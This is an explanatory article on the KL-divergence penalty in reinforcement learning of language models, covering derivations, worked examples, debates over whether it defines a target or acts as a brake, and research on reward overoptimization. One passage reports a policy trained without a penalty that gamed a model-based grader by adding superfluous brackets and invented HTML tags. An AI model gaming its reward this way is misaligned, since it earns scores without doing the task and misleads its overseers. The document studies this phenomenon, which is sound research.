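# What the token-level KL penalty does in reinforcement learning of language models

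## How the penalty enters training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They use it to produce answers that people prefer, or to make the model better at problems with checkable answers. The training often maximizes a reward for good responses minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from an earlier version of itself. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Most training code computes it one token at a time.

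### Text as a sequence of decisions

A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token using these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation for the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

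*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) described this process in reinforcement learning terms. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy (π), a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

The reward, r, is a number that scores a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward is this model's score. A verifiable reward instead comes from checking the answer. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Both kinds of reward usually arrive only at the end of the response, so a response of a thousand tokens may receive a single score.

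No derivative passes through the sampling of tokens or through an answer check, so ordinary gradient descent on the reward is impossible. Training uses the policy gradient, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give in its most common form:

gradient ≈ average over sampled tokens of A_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here a_t is the token at position t, s_t is the text before it, and A_t is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. A step along this gradient raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one.

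The training algorithm has to turn a single score at the end of a response into an advantage for every token. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of the 2017 paper, uses a value function, an additional network that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished response. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that every token in a response then receives the same credit, at least until a KL term is added.

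### The divergence and the objective

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / q(y)]

with the sum running over all outcomes y. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

The KL divergence between the policy, π, and the earlier model, called the reference model or π_ref, depends on the order of the arguments. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over responses that the policy produces. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages the opposite difference over responses that the reference model produces. If the policy stops producing half of what the reference model would produce, reverse KL stays finite but forward KL becomes infinite. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the policy produces a response to which the reference model gives zero probability. Some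 papers swap the two names, so it is safer to go by the formula.

The standard objective uses reverse KL. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, state it in the usual way:

maximize E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses to them. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward each nat of divergence from the reference model cancels, so at β = 0.1, ten nats cancel one unit of reward.

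Nobody can evaluate the KL between two distributions over whole responses directly, because there are too many responses. With the 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, there are around 10^113 possible continuations of just 24 tokens. The chain rule makes the quantity manageable. A response's probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the log-ratio of the whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

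log π(y) − log π_ref(y) = Σ_t [log π(a_t | s_t) − log π_ref(a_t | s_t)]

Now average both sides over responses from the policy. The left side becomes the reverse KL between the two distributions over responses. On the right, hold the text s_t fixed and average over the next token alone: the log-ratio at position t becomes the reverse KL between the two next-token distributions at that point. Averaging over the texts s_t that the policy itself writes gives

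KL(π‖π_ref) over responses = Σ_t E[KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t))]

So the sequence KL equals the expected sum of the token KLs. But differentiating each token's KL separately need not give the gradient of the sequence KL, because the policy also determines which texts s_t come up. Much of the later dispute is about this difference.

### A two-token example

In a simple example, the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is exactly two tokens long. The reference model gives each token probability 0.5 at both positions. The trained policy gives A probability 0.8 at the first position. At the second position, it gives A probability 0.9 if the first token was A, and still 0.5 if the first token was B.

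| Response | Probability under π | Probability under π_ref | Log-ratio, first token | Log-ratio, second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.470 | 0.588 | 1.058 |
| A B | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.470 | −1.609 | −1.139 |
| B A | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.916 | 0 | −0.916 |
| B B | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.916 | 0 | −0.916 |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives a sequence KL of 0.487 nats. Adding the expected KL at each token position gives the same total. The first position contributes 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193. At the second position, the KL is 0.368 after an A and zero after a B. The policy writes an A first 80% of the time, so the second position contributes 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.294.

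Three of the four responses have a negative log-ratio, even though the KL divergence is never negative. A single sampled response therefore gives a noisy estimate of the KL, and for some tokens the penalty slightly increases the reward.

PPO-style training usually subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward at each token and adds a checker's score at the last one. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) gives this construction in full. Suppose β = 0.1 and the checker gives the response A A a score of 1 and every other response 0. The tokens of A A then get rewards of −0.047 and 0.941. The tokens of A B, which is wrong, get −0.047 and +0.161. The second reward is positive because the policy now produces that token less often than the reference model does.

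This is the in-reward placement, where the log-ratio enters as a plain number. GRPO uses the in-loss placement, which adds an estimate of the KL to the training loss, and the software differentiates that estimate. The estimate is computed from the sampled token alone, using one of three common formulas, k1, k2 and k3, which do not all give the same gradient.

### Reference model, last policy and yardstick

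Much confusion about the penalty arises because a typical training run contains more than one earlier model. The reference model is usually the one that training started from. Another model, π_old, sampled the current batch of responses and is only a few updates behind the policy.

PPO needs π_old because it reuses each batch for several gradient steps. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, and large steps on outdated samples can wreck training. The algorithm therefore tracks the ratio π(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t) and clips it, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable than it was under π_old, its reward term stops raising its probability. With each new batch, the current policy becomes the new π_old, and the ratio is measured from there. Rane and colleagues stress that clipping does not bound cumulative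 drift. Many small updates can add up to a large change, so the objective includes π_ref to keep the policy near a fixed reference.

The original PPO paper also tried a KL penalty, which adds to the confusion over names because that penalty measured distance from π_old. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, clipping reached 0.82, the best adaptive KL penalty 0.74 and the best fixed one 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39. These results are evidence about limiting the size of an update, but not about anchoring a language model to its starting point. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty can exactly reproduce the gradient of the clipped objective if its coefficient varies from sample to sample.

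Some papers confuse the reference policy π_ref with π_old, the policy that sampled the batch, or at least use one notation for both. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) introduces a penalty toward "a fixed reference policy" π_ref and then gives π_old as the typical choice for it. The experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) train from scratch and have no pretrained model to serve as a reference, so the KL term in their GRPO baseline measures distance from π_old. Its coefficient is 0.04, the same as in DeepSeekMath. Without the term, GRPO collapsed when the reward was sparse and came only at the end. This result supports limiting the size of policy updates rather than penalizing distance from a fixed reference.

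KL also serves as a measurement that contributes no gradient. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), researchers commonly compare algorithms by how much reward each gets at a fixed KL distance from the initial model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) measures the KL between π_old and the current policy and drops low-scoring responses for which it is too large. The same training recipe also includes an ordinary KL penalty toward a reference model.

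### Which model serves as the reference

In the simplest setup, the reference model is a frozen copy of the initial model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) uses this setup and distinguishes the frozen copy from the policy that sampled the batch.

A reference reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy at intervals. The iterative version of GRPO in DeepSeekMath does this at the start of every round. DeepSeek-R1 also used periodic resets, because the policy can move far from where it began over thousands of steps, and a fixed reference would restrict what it can explore. Resets make the penalty weaker than the same coefficient would with a fixed reference. If each round reached the optimum of the objective, it would multiply the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), up to normalization, where r is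 the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. With the same reward throughout, k rounds at β would then produce the same policy as one round at β/k. Real rounds stop well short of that optimum, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, move the reference gradually toward the policy. After each update, they set the reference model's weights to η times their old value plus (1 − η) times the policy's weights, with η between 0 and 1. As η approaches 1, the reference freezes. At η = 0, the reference is the last policy, and the penalty limits the size of each update. Anchoring and step control therefore differ in how fast the reference moves, which may be why researchers have trouble distinguishing them.

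### Where the penalty came from

Jaques and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to compose melodies and propose drug-like molecules. They kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalized divergence from it. They argued that reinforcement learning in earlier work had overwritten what the network had learned from data. That was tolerable if the reward captured everything that mattered, but theirs did not. For the melody task, for example, it was a set of music-theory rules. They also wanted varied output. Subtracting reverse KL helps with this because −KL(π‖π_ref) equals the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, plus the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's text.

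Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the penalty to pretrained transformers and to rewards learned from human comparisons. They used it as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their tasks of continuing a text in a given style, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because people judged only the style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL, such as 8 nats over 24 tokens, or about a third of a nat per token.

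*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, narrows the stated reasons for the per-token KL penalty to one: "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Overoptimization occurs when a policy's reward-model scores keep rising while people like its answers less. The KL penalty alone evidently did not stop scores on public language benchmarks from falling, so OpenAI also tried mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to restore the lost abilities.

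DeepSeekMath repeated the overoptimization rationale when describing PPO, but it moved the penalty from the reward to the loss. The reason it gave was that this keeps the group-relative advantage simple to compute. Little in the paper suggests that anyone expected the move to change what the penalty does. More recent models differ in whether they use the penalty at all. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among those trained without it and Kimi K2 among those that kept it.

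### Three views of the penalty

These reasons have led to three views of the penalty. The first treats it as defining a target, because the objective has a particular optimum, a reweighted version of the reference model, which training tries to reach. The second treats it as a brake that slows the policy's drift, much as stopping the run earlier would. The third holds that the penalty is dispensable wherever the reward can be trusted, and that its only remaining use is to keep training stable. The views differ on five points. The first is the gradient that the code applies, since reaching the target requires the gradient of the stated objective, while a brake needs only some pull toward the reference model. The second is the signal each token receives, since the reward comes once per response and the penalty comes at every step. The third is response length, since a sum over tokens can penalize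 long answers more than short ones. The fourth is entropy and diversity, since a target would determine how varied the final policy is, while a brake would only delay the loss of variety. The fifth is whether the model keeps the base model's abilities and behaviour, which was the original reason for the penalty but which, on the third view, does not depend on it.

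## The view that the penalty defines a target

With unlimited data and a model able to represent any distribution, the best policy for the penalized objective has a closed form. The reference model, the reward and β determine it before training starts. On the target view, the penalty exists to specify this policy, and training is only a way of approaching it.

### The optimum

For a single prompt, give each response y the weight π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Dividing by the sum of all the weights, Z, turns them into probabilities:

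π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

To see that this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Now put this in place of r in the objective. The reference model cancels, which leaves

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and the objective is lower for every other policy by exactly β · KL(π‖π*), a standard fact that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) also uses. Maximizing the whole objective therefore means minimizing the distance to π*, even though the penalty in the code measures distance from the reference model.

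*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language model researchers later largely rediscovered.

Since β log Z in the identity is constant, a training step up the gradient of the objective is also a step down the gradient of KL(π‖π*), as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out. If the model cannot represent π*, the optimum is the representable policy with the smallest reverse KL to π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) therefore recommends thinking of the objective as distribution matching rather than as reward maximization with a penalty.

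### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales the result. The formula for π* has the same form, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. A small β corresponds to strong evidence. Training is then a form of variational inference, a standard method for approximating a posterior that is too hard to compute. It searches a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest KL to the posterior. Because exp(r/β) isn't the probability of any actual observation, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the more careful term "pseudo-likelihood".

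Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that the penalty is more than an ad hoc fix. If a single response has the highest reward, the best unpenalized policy produces only that response, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A blog post based on the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives the example of a model trained on reward alone that earned 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The model ended up repeating the word as often as possible, although one mention was enough. Generative distributional control, which is not reinforcement learning, minimizes a divergence to a target distribution and gets comparable results. Korbak and colleagues conclude that penalized training succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

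On this view, developers can fail either by choosing a bad target or by choosing a good one and not reaching it. Discarding the reference model's unacceptable samples and drawing again also produces a posterior of this kind, without any training.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that staying close to the original distribution still seemed like a hack. This reader argued that developers should work out what they care about and optimize that, so if they want ten varied samples, they should reward variety. Another replied that this assumes feedback will eventually be good enough to optimize hard, and that if it never is, a policy that amounts to the original model conditioned on some evidence is safer than one that maximizes a flawed score. They disagree about how far to trust the reward, which can't be settled by algebra. A posterior is only as good as its prior and likelihood,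 and the derivation doesn't show that preferences ought to enter as exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues note that the Bayesian view also gives little help in choosing β.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A is wrong and gets a reward of 0, while B and C are correct and get 1. At β = 1 the weights are 0.6, 0.3e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1e ≈ 0.272, which sum to 1.687.

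| Policy | A (wrong) | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.356 | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.644 | 0.121 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.00007 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.99993 | 0.916 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.204 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.303 |

Under both targets, B is three times as probable as C, just as it is under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues give the general rule, which follows because Z cancels in a ratio:

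log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

When the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes whatever β is. Lowering β takes probability away from wrong answers and shares it among the correct ones in their existing proportions, so a correct solution that was rare beside another stays equally rare beside it. (What that does to variety is a matter for the section on entropy and diversity.)

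When rewards are unequal, a small β greatly amplifies the difference. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e^100, or about 10^43. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one group of responses had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05 each, and a rarer group had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95 each. The rule predicts a crossover at β ≈ 0.13, and the trained policy did switch its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

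*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) extends the rule from single responses to groups of responses. If the reward depends only on which option a response picks, π* changes the probabilities of the options but keeps the reference model's distribution of wordings within each option. A model trained only on final answers is therefore not at π* if its style also changes among equally rewarded responses.

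### The target one token at a time

A model produces tokens rather than whole responses, so π* must also be expressible as a rule for the next token. The formula keeps its shape, with a value in place of the reward:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(V(s, a)/β), where V(s, a) = β log E[exp(r/β)]

The expectation is over the reference model's completions of the response after token a. With a right-or-wrong reward and a very small β, this becomes ordinary Bayes' rule: each token's probability is scaled by how much that token changes the reference model's chance of finishing with a correct answer.

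V is not the expected reward. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that reweighting each token by its ordinary advantage leads to π* only under a special condition on the normalizing constants. Although the penalty is computed token by token, its target π* is a distribution over whole responses. In the two-token example from the previous section, the reference model gives each token probability 0.5, and only A A is correct. The three wrong responses have equal reference probabilities and equal rewards, so π* makes them equally probable. Reweighting token by token with the reference model's advantages, at β = 0.1, instead makes B A about 74 times as probable as A B.

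### How far the target can lie from the reference

The reference model itself pays no penalty, so its score on the objective is its expected reward. The optimum must score at least as well:

E_π*[r] − β · KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ E_π_ref[r]

Rearranging shows that the distance KL(π*‖π_ref) is at most the gain in expected reward divided by β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gain is at most 1, so the distance is at most 1/β nats. At β = 0.1 the limit is 10 nats. At β = 0.001 it is 1,000 nats, which is so loose that it allows a policy that always writes one fixed response with probability about 10^−434 under the reference model.

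The argument uses only the fact that π* scores no worse than the reference model, so the bound holds for any policy that scores at least as well as the reference. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the objective never falls during idealized training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Such a run therefore stays within 1/β nats of the reference model throughout, averaged over prompts, if it starts there.

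Right-or-wrong rewards allow a second, usually much tighter bound. Let p be the reference model's probability of answering correctly, and let the filtered model be the reference model with its wrong answers removed. Filtering raises the probability of each correct response from π_ref(y) to π_ref(y)/p, so each log-ratio is −log p, and so is the filtered model's KL from the reference. The filtered model also gets the maximum reward. If π* had a larger KL than this, it would incur a larger penalty for no more reward and could not be the optimum. So KL(π*‖π_ref) is at most −log p, however small β is.

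In the worked example, p is 0.4 and the bound is 0.916 nats, which the β = 0.1 target already matches to three decimals. The bound is 6.9 nats for a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, and 13.8 nats for one it solves once in a million. These bounds apply to the whole response, so 6.9 nats spread over a thousand tokens is less than 0.01 nats per token. If a trained policy is further than −log p from the reference on some prompt, it has moved beyond any target that this objective can define there, and the reward does not explain the excess.

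The same arithmetic suggests a way to test the target view against its rivals. Under π*, the odds of a right answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). At β = 0.04, the coefficient in DeepSeekMath, that factor is about 7 × 10^10. Even if the reference model solves a problem only one time in a million, the target solves it more than 99.99% of the time. Lowering β from 0.04 to 0.001 therefore barely moves the target for right-or-wrong rewards, and if the change makes a large difference to a real run, the target doesn't explain it. Scores from a learned reward model, by contrast, vary continuously, so each reduction in β shifts the target further towards the top-scoring responses.

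### Ties between correct policies

With a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty, all policies that are always correct have the same expected reward. In the table, "always B" and "always C" both score 1, and so does any mixture of the two. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy of binary rewards.

Any penalty breaks the tie. An always-correct policy q scores 1 − β · KL(q‖π_ref), and its divergence from the reference splits into two parts:

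KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖filtered model) − log p

The second part is the same for every such q, so the filtered model is the closest always-correct policy, and π* approaches it as β goes to zero. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, regard the filtered model as the ideal result of training against a checker, since it removes the errors and leaves everything else unchanged. On this argument, even a tiny penalty puts the optimum close to the filtered model, whereas without a penalty every always-correct policy is equally good.

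But the tie-break is weak. At β = 0.001, the filtered model in the example scores 0.0003 higher than "always B", so a loss of 0.03 percentage points in accuracy would cancel its lead. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies on a problem with five possible responses. The first is right 93% of the time and has nearly the same mix of correct answers as the filtered model. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. If β is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective. A model that can only approximate the filtered model may therefore end up concentrated on a few answers.

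The penalty may also be unnecessary for choosing among policies that are always correct. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove, under regularity conditions, that policy gradient without a penalty converges to the always-correct policy closest to its starting point. The theorem requires the set of available policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set, and neural networks do not generally meet this condition. It also treats training as alternating between two projections, one onto the always-correct policies and one back onto the policies that the model can represent.

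Ordinary gradient steps behave differently even in the three-response example. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The score of a correct response then rises at a rate proportional to its probability, so the ratio of B's probability to C's grows. By the time 99% of answers are correct, B is 24 times as probable as C instead of three times. Shenfeld and colleagues found that unpenalized training stayed much closer to the base model than supervised training at the same accuracy. But in a small image task where they could compute the closest correct solution exactly, supervised training on that solution preserved more of the old skills than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that the implicit preference for nearby policies is real but inexact, and that an explicit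 penalty can still be useful.

### Whether training gets there

Song and Zhu measured how close a real training run comes to the optimum described above, using Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model. In one task the model chose which of seven safety tests to run next, and in the other it chose between four steps in checking a physics calculation. The reward depended only on the choice. Training lasted eight rounds of four updates each, with the log-ratio subtracted from the reward and the reference reset after every round. Because there were so few options, Song and Zhu could sample each situation 4,096 times and find the value of β whose target best fitted the trained policy.

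At a nominal β of 0.375, the fitted β was about 3.0 times the nominal value in the safety task and 3.5 times in the physics task. If every round had reached its optimum, the eight resets would have combined to give a β of 0.047 relative to the original model, but the safety policy ended near 0.14. Training nearly reached the target when β was 1.5 or more. At 0.375, it came that close only after Song and Zhu raised the product of learning rate and update steps per round to eight times the default.

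The formula predicted the shape of the change better than its size. With β fitted, its predictions for each choice correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 and 0.89. This is good evidence that π* gives the direction of training. It is weaker evidence about where a typical run ends, because the responses were at most 32 tokens long and the coefficients were far above the 0.04 or 0.001 used in many reasoning runs. The shortfall also grew as β fell. Simulations in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) show a policy converging toward π* under a strong penalty, but with five options and a million rounds of learning.

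A policy that reaches the target on the training prompts may still miss it on others. The penalty is an average over the training set, and an average of 1 nat is compatible with 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred. On a prompt outside the set, neither the reward nor the penalty applies, and the policy changes only because all prompts share the same weights. Song and Zhu found negligible changes in the physics task after training on the safety task, but this evidence covers only two narrow tasks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* adds that the penalty limits the amount of change but not its direction. An unwanted behaviour can rise from 1% of responses to 50% with a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats.

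The derivation also assumes that the code follows the gradient of the stated objective. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect have penalized forward KL instead. With that penalty, the objective has a different optimum, β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the worked example at β = 0.1, the policy at this optimum is wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.007% for π*.

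Finally, a policy can pass through these targets without any penalty. Natural policy gradient is a variant that measures step size by the change in the policy's distribution rather than in its weights. It raises the scores of equally rewarded responses at equal rates. With a single prompt, after time t it reaches π_ref(y) · exp(t · r(y)), up to normalization, which is the target for β = 1/t. In this idealized setting, choosing β is equivalent to choosing when to stop. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves a corresponding result for entropy penalties in sequential decision problems. Although *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) relies on the Bayesian reading for its safety proposals, it says that in practice explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping early at a chosen KL.

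## The view that the penalty is a brake

One view is that the penalty only limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. If so, a developer could drop it, stop the run at the right moment, and do just as well. This view goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against flawed reward models and measured how the quality of the answers changed.

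### An experiment with an artificial judge

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive because they have to rate responses at many points in many runs. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then used each small model's score as a proxy reward to train a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with PPO. The KL coefficient was zero in all but one set of runs.

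The proxy reward kept rising during training, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL from the initial policy, this formula fits the gold reward:

R(d) = d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d)

Both constants are fitted, and β_RL is not the KL coefficient β. In this formula, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e times that value, where the KL is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. The formula has infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold very early in training.

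Larger proxy models had a smaller β_RL and nearly the same α_RL, so the decline came later and the peak was higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but the reward peaked at almost the same KL.

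Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Gao and colleagues ran the same experiment with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even with 60,000 samples the KL is only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL for a comparable gain. A policy can change in ways that increase the KL without affecting either reward, and a small, well-chosen change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. This is a difficulty for the brake view, which relies heavily on KL distance.

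### The penalty sweep

In the remaining set of runs, the policy and the proxy both had 1.2 billion parameters, and the researchers varied the KL coefficient. With stronger penalties, the KL and the gold reward levelled off earlier. But the curves of gold reward against KL coincided, so a penalized run that settled at some KL had the same gold reward as an unpenalized run passing through that KL. The researchers call the effect on the gold score "akin to early stopping".

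At a given KL, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized runs, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO also limits each update, which slows the policy's drift from the initial model. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why. The experiments therefore compared runs that had both brakes with runs that had only PPO's limit.

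### What early stopping leaves unexplained

Two policies can have the same gold reward and the same KL but behave differently. In the three-response example from the previous section, a policy that always answers B and a policy that answers B 39% of the time and C 61% of the time are both always correct, and both have a KL of 1.204 nats from the reference. The policies in the sweep must also have differed, because their proxy rewards differed at the same KL.

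The target view predicts the higher proxy reward. No policy with the same KL as the closed-form optimum π* has a higher proxy reward, so a penalty that steers training toward π* should raise the proxy reward at each KL. The gold reward did not rise with it, so the extra proxy reward came from error in the proxy. The sweep is therefore compatible with the target view, provided that π* has no higher gold reward than the policies an unpenalized run passes through.

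If the penalty did no more than early stopping does, an unpenalized run stopped at a good point should match a penalized one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares penalized and unpenalized runs of Qwen 2.5 models trained to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The researchers stopped all runs early, using the win rate during training. Without a penalty, the models beat the reference answers 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2% of the time at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With a penalty, they beat them 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% of the time.

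This is evidence against the view that the penalty is only a brake. However, the comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the researchers chose the best of several values of β at each size and the unpenalized runs had no corresponding setting to tune.

In the same paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on grade-school mathematics using scores from another language model of the same size. Its true accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with a penalty, but fell to 1.9% without one. In such runs without regularization, the policy learned to get undeserved high scores by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags.

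### How far is too far

The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods use the closed-form optimum to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fit the policy to preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) with seven values of β on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a loose KL budget performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

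Gao's formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate more strongly than the formula's logarithmic term. Model size mattered here, unlike in Gao's experiments. With the same settings, the smallest model drifted much further and overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO.

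Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. For a KL budget K and M comparisons, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

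where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget of K nats is enough to pick the best of about e^K random responses. But M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p are relevant. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further divergence can only exploit the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful budget by just 2.3 nats.

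To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold reward grew with √(log M) (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well.

The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights sampled responses by exp(r/β), which approximates π* without any training. The same limit appeared there, so overoptimization doesn't happen only when training misses its target. With a flawed reward, lowering β can move the target itself past the point where the gold reward peaks. A hump therefore can't be used to decide between the target view and the brake view. The newer law supports Gao's finding that the gain at first grows like the square root of KL, and it adds a rule for the budget. But Aouad and colleagues did not train policies,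 so they have not tested Gao's formula for the decline under reinforcement learning.

### When no KL budget is small enough

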